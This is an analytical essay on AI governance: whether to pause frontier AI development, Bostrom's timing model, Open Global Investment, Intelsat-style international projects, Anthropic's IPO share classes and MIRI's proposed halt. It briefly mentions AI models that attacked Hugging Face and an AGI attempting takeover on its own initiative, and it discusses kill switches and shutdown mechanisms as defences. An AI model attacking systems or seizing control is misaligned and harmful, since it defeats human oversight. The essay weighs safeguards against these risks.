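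Much of this objection was reasonable at the time, and Amodei has since said something similar about 2023. But by 2026 researchers had plenty to study in models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, without anyone training a stronger model, so the objection is now weak against a pause of a year or two.

The objection that a pause would hinder safety research remains strong against a pause lasting decades. Researchers would first solve the problems that are easy to see in existing models, and would then have to guess which solutions would work on systems nobody had built. A broad ban on AI research could also stop safety work that makes models more capable.

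### Less cautious developers

If a careful company obeys a pause and a careless one ignores it, the world may end up with more dangerous AI than if neither had stopped. Researchers who dislike the rules could also move to countries without them. Bostrom (2026) adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause exempting national security could push AI development from civilian companies into the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses.

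This is a good argument against a long pause in one country and for making an agreement as wide as enforcement allows, but a weaker one against a leader pausing and giving up some of its lead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger were clear by then, the competitor might stop too. But this option requires a lead, and he writes that leads are currently a few months at most.

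### Surveillance

At a DealBook panel on AGI in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, who runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

Whether Hodak is right depends mostly on how long the ban lasts. Pausing the largest training runs for six months would require inspectors only in big data centres. Governments already track nuclear material and dangerous chemicals without watching everyone's home. But a ban lasting decades might eventually extend to home computers. Some critics consider a world government with that much power an existential danger, because nobody could escape or overthrow it. Supporters of a long pause have to show that this danger is smaller than the one they want to avoid, while supporters of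 a short pause mainly have to show that the inspections would end.

### A temporary stop that becomes permanent

Bostrom describes how a pause could continue indefinitely without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Governments could postpone the restart each time the date came, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each generation of officials might also be replaced by another that is young and healthy enough to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases. The risk is greatest under a single international body with wide discretion, which is also the kind of body that could best enforce a pause.

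A pause could also drive away investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on investors, who are easily frightened and hard to bring back. A pause would then probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little funding in which AI advanced only as chips gradually improved.

This partly conflicts with the fear of an overhang. If investors left, companies would buy fewer chips, leaving less computing power for a sudden jump. If investors kept funding chip purchases in expectation of a restart, there would be no winter. A pause could cause either problem, but an opponent should not give both full weight.

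A fixed end date is the simplest way to keep a pause from becoming permanent. Pausing also has the advantage that a later government can lift a pause that has gone on too long, however difficult the politics, whereas nobody can undo human extinction. The exception would be a regime so powerful that no later government could change its rules.

### Pausing now or later

Many people who accept a pause in principle want to wait until AI is near human level. They think the world would be willing to stop for only a limited time, perhaps a year. Near human level, researchers would have the most revealing models to study and the most capable assistants to help them. An early pause might waste the opportunity, and if no disaster followed, the public might be less willing to listen the next time.

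Gan's model partly supports delaying a pause, because later safety research may be more productive and its findings have less time to go out of date. But waiting risks a catastrophe before the pause begins.

Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* for pausing as soon as possible rather than waiting for human-level AI. Human-level AI would be extremely valuable, so companies and governments would have much more to give up. A pause at that level would also leave less time to respond to cheating, since a violator would start closer to a dangerous system. Somebody would also have to recognise when to pause, which is difficult when measurements of progress disagree.

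Even if each month of a late pause were worth three months of an early one, waiting would be the worse choice if the late pause were less than a third as likely to happen as the early one. Nobody has good estimates of either number. The dispute also depends on whether an early pause uses up the willingness to pause again. It did not for OpenAI, which stopped some of its training in summer 2026 and still held back a finished model that autumn. One company's decisions are weak evidence about governments, but an early pause could also be used to train the inspectors and test the equipment that a later one would need.

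Dickens makes the stronger argument about feasibility, while the people who would wait make the stronger argument about research. Preparing verification methods now would help either side.

### What a year costs people alive today

Even a pause that goes to plan has a downside, because superintelligence might have saved many of the people who die during it. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population.

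Suppose that a good outcome would cure disease and ageing, a bad one would kill everyone, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% if developers launch superintelligence today. Somebody alive now has an 80% chance of benefiting. If developers wait a year, that person has to survive the year, which has a 99.2% chance, and then the launch has to go well. Waiting is better if the new chance of a good outcome, *q*, satisfies

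0.992 × *q* > 0.80, so *q* > 0.8065

The delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about 0.65 percentage points, which is a low threshold. In Gan's figures, even the third year of a joint pause raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 93.3% to 97.7%, about six times the gain needed to justify it.

The longer the pause, the more it must improve safety to be worthwhile for people alive now. A ten-year pause would have to raise the chance of safe AI by 6.7 percentage points. After 28 years, waiting could not benefit them overall even if it made AI perfectly safe, because more than a fifth of them would have died. The limit would come sooner, since their death rate would rise as they aged.

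People's interests also differ. To benefit from a year's delay, a healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying this year needs a gain of 0.06 points, while an 80-year-old with a 5% chance needs 4.2. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have the most reason to want superintelligence soon, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off should therefore tolerate less delay.

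### Bostrom's model of delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. With an extinction risk of *x*, launching now gives them more expected life than never launching if

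(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The model's limit is high mainly because of the assumption that superintelligence would let people live for many centuries.

The more useful version allows for waiting. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate *r*. The expected number of remaining years for a launch at time *t* is

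*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>

The first part is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is greatest when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

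In the model, if research lowers the risk by 10% each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone; if research lowers it by 50% a year, the best time is when the risk has fallen to 3.4%. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
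| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the danger is high and safety research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting often achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short delay is enough to finish the work.

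Reasonable changes to the assumptions alter the best delay considerably. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. If people also value the future 3% less for each year they have to wait, it grows to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. If each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before, they should wait 1.1 years.

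Bostrom then assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system and use it as an assistant. In his scenarios, research lowers the risk by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next 12 months. Progress later slows to 2% a year. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause after reaching AGI is about nine months for an initial risk of 20% and 16 months for a risk of 50%.

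This is the basis of Bostrom's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If decision-makers could also choose when AGI arrived, the best choice in the model would often be to hurry. With AGI ten years away and an initial risk of 20%, they would ideally build it immediately and then pause for 16 months. Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 or 16 months, the points at which he assumes research slows down. The model is weak evidence that a short, late pause is best, because its results depend heavily on a research schedule that nobody has observed.

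Safety testing gives decision-makers a reason to end a pause when a system passes demanding tests rather than on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the delay by two years because some systems pass early, although the average risk rises slightly.

The death rate is a more basic problem. Bostrom's simplest model turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.8% of people die in a year, because deaths are concentrated in old age. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three. With 0.8% in the same formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is almost 11 years instead of eight months. The delay would be somewhat shorter if the model also accounted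 for death rates rising as today's population ages, but still much longer than eight months.

### Whose interests count

The model covers only people who already exist, and mainly how long and how well they live. Philosophers call this kind of view person-affecting. Bostrom says that he has left future generations for later work, and that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

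In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says he thinks this disclaimer lets Bostrom make a case for haste without taking responsibility for it. He also objects that the model leaves out what people want. He suspects most people would refuse to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

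The consent argument is strong, because surgeons ask patients before operating, but it does not settle how long to wait. People with fatal illnesses might equally object that nobody asked them before delaying a cure.

Readers raised other objections in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another reader argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. A third complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such progress could justify a much longer wait, and says that waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five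 years.

Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own considered position, but that it might be one part of a more complicated ethics. He also argued that concern for parents, who have less time to wait, partly balances concern for children. This second argument is fair for living relatives, but it does not address people's wish for humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

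Counting future generations changes the arithmetic far more than any of Bostrom's adjustments. Return to the one-year delay with an 80% chance of a good outcome, and suppose that a good outcome would allow 100 future people to live for every person alive now, each counting equally. The delay still costs 0.8% of the present population its chance to benefit, but the future people lose nothing by starting a year later. Waiting is now better if

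*q* × (0.992 + 100) > 0.80 × (1 + 100)

The required gain falls from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.006. If each future person counts for only a tenth as much as a living one, the required gain is still just 0.06 points. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk.

On this view, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster ends humanity before superintelligence can help prevent it, rather than the deaths from disease and old age in the meantime. If that chance were 0.1% a year, the required gain would rise to about 0.09 points, far below what people alive today would need if they counted only themselves.

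## How investment-based governance would work

Even if AGI goes well, most of the money will go first to the owners of the companies that build it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes spreading that ownership across the world. He calls the model "very imperfect" and recommends judging it against alternatives that governments might realistically adopt. The model is mainly for the period before superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may have to change fundamentally.

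### Opening up a company

Bostrom's fullest example is an American company called AGI Corp. His proposal for it amounts to five steps:

1. The company sells shares on a stock exchange, if it doesn't already. It could be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.
2. People and institutions all over the world buy the shares, including charities, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states. Foreign governments can buy too, even rivals of the United States, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country.
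3. The company issues several classes of share, so that some owners get more votes than others for the same claim on profits.
4. The company and various governments make expropriation as difficult and costly as they can.
5. The host government regulates the company. It can block products it considers unsafe, or stop work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards.

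Regulating the company while protecting its owners would be delicate. The American government would keep its power to stop a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Investors and officials could easily disagree about whether a very expensive safety rule broke that promise.

Bostrom thinks the world already roughly fits the model. In mid-2025, anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, or in Meta, though a few people controlled both companies. The model is therefore partly an argument against moving away from the present arrangement, especially by nationalising AI development.

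### Votes without profits

In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. The holder of 100 Class C shares therefore has

100 × 1,000 = 100,000 votes,

as many as the holders of 100,000 Class A shares, who would collect a thousand times as much profit.

A very small stake can be enough to control a company. Suppose it has a million shares, of which 1,000 are Class C and the rest Class A. The Class C holders have 1,000,000 votes and everyone else has 999,000, so people entitled to 0.1% of the profits can win every vote.

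Bostrom suggests that anyone in the world could buy Class A shares, while only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Class C shares might also go to the founders. The United States could offer them to countries that help it restrict chip exports, for example. This would make the shares useful in diplomacy, but wide ownership would not necessarily bring wide influence. In a company with 100,000 Class A shares and 100 Class C shares, a country that bought 20% of the total, all in Class A, would have only about 10% of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the share classes do not ensure this.

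### Protecting the owners

An AGI company's own government would be tempted to seize it, because the company might make enormous profits, matter a great deal to the military and employ few voters, while being blamed for other people's lost jobs. Bostrom suggests that political leaders pledge their support when the company starts and renew the pledge periodically, ideally backing it with laws and treaties. The company could also hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and put data centres in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything.

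His most unusual suggestion would give other countries a way to switch off data centres inside the United States. Each of *M* countries would use its own cryptographic key to send the data centres a signed message at regular intervals. The data centres would run only while messages kept arriving from at least *N* countries. To stop them, *M* − *N* + 1 countries would have to withhold their messages.

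For example, if there were nine countries and the data centres needed messages from at least four of them to keep running, any six could halt the data centres by staying silent, but five could not. If the American government seized the company, the other countries could withhold their messages until it respected their rights again.

The threshold also makes accidental shutdowns unlikely. Suppose each of the nine countries independently had a 5% chance of failing to send a message on time. If every message were necessary, the data centres would stop 37% of the time. If any four were enough, they would stop about one time in a million.

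However, the United States would control the buildings. Before seizing the company, its government could try to remove the switches or copy the model's weights to chips without them. The keys would therefore need hardware that could resist tampering by a state, which may take years to develop. Without that hardware, the keys might delay a seizure but would be unlikely to prevent one.

### One company or several

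OGI-1 has a single leading company, and its host government helps it stay ahead. The government might give the company subsidies and tax breaks, restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive antitrust law so that it could buy its competitors. OGI-N has several companies and none of this special treatment, which is much closer to how the industry works now.

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. Several companies would probably make faster progress and charge customers less. No one company would have as much power, and an investor who could not tell which would win could buy shares in all of them. But if one company refused to sell something profitable and harmful, another might sell it instead. A single company with a large lead would have more room to be careful.

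OGI-1 fits poorly with the rest of the proposal, because the competitors have shareholders too. A government that cut off competitors' chip supply to help one favoured company would damage those shareholders' property while promising to respect property rights. It would also rely heavily on that company's managers.

### Three reasons for the model

Bostrom's first reason is that laws and customs protecting property are old and well tested. He expects them to survive the strain of AGI better than an institution invented for the purpose.

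Bostrom also wants powerful people everywhere to own shares, because politicians and wealthy investors who do so have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Rival countries can buy shares instead of racing or turning to sabotage. Bostrom admits that shares alone are certainly not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own projects, but thinks they might make those projects a little less urgent.

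An official who owns shares in an AGI company has the same personal reason to oppose an expensive safety rule as to oppose nationalisation. Investment-based governance relies on the host government to regulate the company, so officials would need to keep their investments separate from their decisions.

His third reason is that the model is politically feasible. Companies and investors would lose less than under nationalisation, and governments would not have to find the money or negotiate a treaty first. Feasibility is probably the model's greatest strength, especially if AGI is only a few years away.

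### Whether it would be fairer than a national project

Bostrom compares the model with an American government project similar to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. To calculate it, line up the world's people from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total that each fraction of them owns. If *B* is the area under that curve, then

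*G* = 1 − 2*B*

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. If they owned the national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rise in a straight line. The triangle under it would have an area of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so *G* = 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

The Gini coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89. Bostrom estimates that it is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership, because the rich hold more of their wealth in shares. On this measure, open investment is slightly less unequal than a national project. He thinks the real gap would be larger, since governments around the world would tax shareholders' gains and spend the money on people who own no shares. The comparison also assumes that Americans would control a national project equally, which is optimistic. Even Harry Truman, who was vice president,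 did not learn about the Manhattan Project until after President Roosevelt's death.

However, the Gini coefficient doesn't show where the inequality is. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and they would own almost half of AGI Corp if its ownership followed the same pattern. In the equally shared American project, no 1% of the world's population could own more than 1/4.2, or about 24%. Open investment has the lower Gini coefficient because it includes many moderately wealthy people outside the United States, but it gives far more to those at the very top.

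The measure also counts shares instead of votes. If founders hold shares with 1,000 votes each, influence could be much more unequal than ownership. A poor family in Malawi would own almost nothing either way. Bostrom answers that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of such people, who he argues would have even less say under most realistic alternatives. A project owned equally by everyone on Earth would have a Gini coefficient of 0, but he doubts that those who hold power now would agree to one.

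### Intelsat for AGI

States could also own an AGI project together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, bases this approach on Intelsat. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite communications network. Members invested money, earned a return and voted in proportion to how much they used the system.

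The United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat, and its share could not fall below 50.5% under the first agreements. But it needed another 12.5% from other members for important decisions. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent. New agreements capped the American vote at 40% from 1973, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this example into a detailed design. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would divide the equity as follows:

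- The United States would have 52%.
- The other eight founders would have 15% between them.
- Countries that follow the project's rules would share 10%, half of it equally and half by population.
- Other investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages. They could include companies and individuals, but only countries would vote.

The United States could therefore win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought wants these limits mainly so that no single country controls superintelligence, and accepts the American majority because the United States would be unlikely to join otherwise.

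Without the second condition, that six of the nine founders agree, the United States could pass major decisions without any other country's vote if companies and individuals bought the whole 23%. Their shares would carry no votes, so the American stake would be 52/77 of the remaining votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Forethought's summary includes the second condition, but its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

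Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That limit is just above the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Countries outside the project that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and then superintelligence, using training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

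Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders consented. These measures have the same purpose as Bostrom's keys, and the same weakness if one country can disable them.

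Bostrom sees some advantages in this kind of arrangement. A partnership between governments might seem a more dignified way to introduce AGI than having a foreign company do it, and members could agree to exempt their profits from American tax. But treaties are slow, and the purest versions would exclude private investors, so fewer influential people would have money at stake. The cost could also be daunting, since Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid in proportion to their equity, the eight smaller ones would together owe $150 billion for that run alone.

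The timing of renegotiation is more troubling. Intelsat's members accepted an American majority partly because the first agreements were temporary. Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But five years of controlling AGI might give the United States the power to ignore its partners, which satellites did not give it.

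### Objections to open investment

When Bostrom published the paper online, critics raised several objections, including that OGI does not build toward a pause. One critic argued that OGI would legitimise a vast fortune for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. That critic had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, then valued at $1 billion, for fear of contributing to existential risk.

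Bostrom replied that these people had invested their time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He thought moral praise and blame were better responses. Governments could also raise taxes, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. A rate close to 100% would be confiscation and no longer fit the model.

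This is a reasonable defence of people who have already invested, but it does little to discourage anyone from taking similar risks next year. A tax announced now, at a rate that rises with the danger a company creates, would be fairer than one imposed later. But it would be hard to design, because nobody agrees on how to measure the danger.

Other critics doubted that foreign governments would trust an American promise, particularly one from President Trump. Bostrom thought they overstated the problem, since foreigners still wanted American assets and yields on long-term government bonds were not especially high. In a later version of the paper, he argued that property law may be more reliable than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty with a new statute, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, including from foreigners. His example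 of a broken promise is the United States' decision in 1946 to cut Britain off from nuclear technology the two countries had developed together.

Bond yields are weak evidence here because they indicate whether investors expect the United States to repay its debts, not whether it would leave a company alone once that company could decide the outcome of a war. Compensation may not be enough either. In another of Bostrom's cases, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux Nation about $100 million in 1980 for land that the government had seized a century earlier. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. A foreign government that lost its votes in AGI Corp might also find money inadequate.

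Chinese guarantees are even more doubtful, because the state interferes more in companies and investors have weaker protection in court. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable, since such a version would by definition give investors reasonable assurances. He is right about the definition, but an investor deciding whether to buy shares in a Chinese laboratory would care how likely those assurances are.

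The most fundamental objection is that an AGI company might become the most valuable organisation in history, and its shareholders could use the resulting power to block any later reform. Control of the technology would depend on wealth, and an arrangement intended as temporary could become permanent.

Bostrom's main defence against abuses of power is that both the company and the host government would have to approve whatever the company did, while a government project needs only the government's approval. He also notes that officials, like executives, misuse their positions. These are good reasons to prefer OGI to a secret state project, but they are less convincing as an answer to entrenchment, because two vetoes make it harder to do anything new, including taking power away from the shareholders.

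### What Anthropic sold in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares in the sale at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

Anthropic's public offering was the largest stock-market debut in history, but it sold only a small part of the company. The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic placed in its own Public Benefit Fund made up about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, which implies that the public offering was roughly 7%. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for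 ordinary individual investors. That would be less than 2% of the company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
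| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. It also reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the sale and Google owned 13.4%, and that neither stake carried ordinary votes.

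Anthropic has separated votes from profits more sharply than Bostrom's illustration does. A sovereign wealth fund that bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. Issuing more shares would not reduce the founders' voting power either, because their one Class F share carries 50.1% however many shares exist. However, if the founders cannot reach a majority, their share follows the Class A vote, and it disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

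Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. This could be good for safety, since founders who cannot be outvoted are free to give up profits. But it leaves outsiders dependent on the founders' judgement, a dependence Bostrom hoped wide ownership would reduce. The founders have at least each pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

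The sale mainly advanced the first of Bostrom's steps, opening the company to investors. It did little to protect those investors from expropriation, because only governments can make most of the promises required. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors, along with "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology.

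SpaceX also went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded, so the industry increasingly resembles OGI-N, though without its international guarantees.

OpenAI is the main exception. It was worth $852 billion in June, when it filed confidentially for an initial public offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). It had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), and it later ruled out going public in 2026. Until it goes public, most people can own part of OpenAI only indirectly, through listed companies that have invested in it, such as Microsoft and SoftBank.

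## Whether a pause and shared ownership are separate paths

The simplest reason to think that a pause and open global investment (OGI) address separate issues is that neither brings about the other. By the end of November 2026, anyone with a brokerage account could own shares in Anthropic, but ordinary shareholders could not make it stop training its next model. A government order to stop would not have changed who owned the company.

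Bostrom assumes that companies will develop AGI, and a pause doesn't change who owns those companies. Governments could therefore adopt open global investment (OGI), a pause, both or neither. A nationalised project is a rival to OGI because the same company can't belong both to the American government and to investors all over the world, but a company with shareholders in fifty countries can still pause development for a year.

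This argument is mostly right about a short pause but much weaker for a halt lasting decades, because whoever decides how such a halt ends may also decide who gets to build AGI.

### What Bostrom conceded

When a reader commented online on Bostrom's paper that the only safe AGI was no AGI, Bostrom agreed that OGI would presumably be the wrong choice for anyone who wanted to stop AGI completely. He had presented OGI as an alternative to other ways of organising development, such as a Manhattan Project or an Intelsat, and the paper did not address whether developing AGI was desirable. He added that he thought people were more likely to align AI than to shut it down.

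Bostrom was talking about a complete stop. He did not say that a temporary pause would conflict with OGI, or that a pause was not a form of governance. The stronger claim that a pause is a different kind of proposal, not meant as another path to governing AGI, comes from a summary of the debate for newcomers, not from Bostrom.

Bostrom's other work suggests that a person can consistently support both a pause and shared ownership. In his paper on timing, he favours a brief pause once AGI exists, although he warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In the OGI paper, he writes that the model is compatible with international coordination, particularly coordination that involves setting standards, monitoring or enforcing rules rather than owning or running AI projects. A treaty limiting training runs would be coordination of this kind.

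### Whether a halt is a way of governing AI

Another reader saw nothing in OGI to deal with an AGI that tried to take over the world on its own initiative. Bostrom replied that OGI didn't particularly address this, but that the concern applied to all the governance models. He added that OGI at least has two vetoes, the company's and the host government's.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, replied that Bostrom was wrong to say all the models share this weakness. Scher's team had proposed stopping development before superintelligence, which deals with the risk of a takeover by preventing anyone from building a system capable of one. If Bostrom wanted to count vetoes, Scher thought roughly every nuclear-armed country would have one under this plan.

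MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that plan compares it with three other ways the world could respond to advanced AI: an American national project, light-touch regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. MIRI judges all four by how well they prevent loss of control, misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule. Under MIRI's preferred plan, countries would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects and checking that none remain. They could then use it to halt frontier development. MIRI thinks countries could agree to build the switch before they agree that they need a halt.

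MIRI's four scenarios don't include Bostrom's Open Global Investment (OGI) model. The closest is light-touch regulation, in which governments leave most decisions to the companies. MIRI's main criticism of that scenario is that it does nothing about loss of control. This criticism would be too harsh for OGI, because Bostrom's model allows the host government to stop development, although it doesn't require it to.

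Scher has the stronger argument, because a rule that bars everyone from building something is governance in any ordinary sense. But a halt and OGI are still compatible. A nuclear test ban, for example, is part of how the world governs nuclear weapons, and a country can sign one whether the state or private shareholders own its uranium mines.

### The brakes in Bostrom's model

How much the two vetoes are worth depends on how many companies there are. Suppose the host government has a 50% chance of blocking a dangerous system, and each company independently has a 50% chance of deciding not to build it. With one company, the chance that nobody builds it is

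0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

With five companies, all five have to hold back if the government does not act, so the chance falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 52%. The government accounts for 50% of that, and the companies' caution adds less than 2 percentage points. Neither veto applies to a company based in another country.

This is why Bostrom links the ability to pause to OGI-1, the version with a single leading company. He writes that the leader may need to stop at some critical level of capability while its alignment team tests additional safeguards, and that pausing is harder with competitors close behind. To hold them back, the United States could license only the chosen company and press other countries to ban competing projects. OGI-1 would then already include something like a halt for every developer except the leader.

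Forethought's proposed international project has the same feature. Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, even a short one, partly because being able to pause for a few months at a time during an explosion of progress could be hugely valuable. The project's larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in return for more control over when to stop and start. This is a gamble because the project would certainly speed up development, even if the pause never happened.

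Bostrom recommends OGI partly because the companies and their investors would find it agreeable. One reader also objected that they would find it much less agreeable if the government used its power to stop them. Bostrom replied that they would still prefer it to having their companies shut down, nationalised or beaten by a government project. That holds if the government only imposes occasional safety rules, but a government that halted development for years would be doing much of what he says they want to avoid.

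Selling shares can also speed up development. Anthropic's public offering raised enough for nine training runs at $10 billion each. As a partial remedy, another reader suggested that foreign governments buy shares only from existing investors, so that the company gets no new money. But heavy buying would still raise the share price, which would let the company raise money more cheaply. A government that wanted both wide ownership and slower development would have to limit training as well.

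### How a pause distributes power

A pause leaves ownership of AI companies' shares unchanged, but it changes what the shares are worth and who makes the important decisions. Whether a pause preserves the leader's advantage or removes it, shareholders do not make the most important decision, which is when to restart.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the executive council, at first only the United States and China, amend the agreement by consensus. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The council would invite everyone to a review conference every three years. If a Japanese pension fund held voting shares in an American AGI company, the fund would have a small say in what the company did with its existing models, but Japan would have no vote on when the company could build a better one.

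The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and "keep them under democratic control". The second condition is about who controls AI, which OGI is also meant to address. It would be hard to argue that a company met this condition if seven founders held 50.1% of the general vote. A pause on these terms might therefore last until companies like Anthropic had changed their voting rules, even if their models were safe.

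Forethought's design joins the two approaches more directly, by offering equity to countries that stop training frontier models. A country that did so without joining the project would be "in good standing". It would receive a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

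The equity would be a modest reward for a large country. If nearly every country qualified for part of the 10% set aside, China would get about 1% of the project. It could join and buy more, but 1% looks like too little in return for giving up its own frontier companies. China might value the promise about sovereignty more than the equity, if it believed the promise.

### Whether shareholders would want to stop

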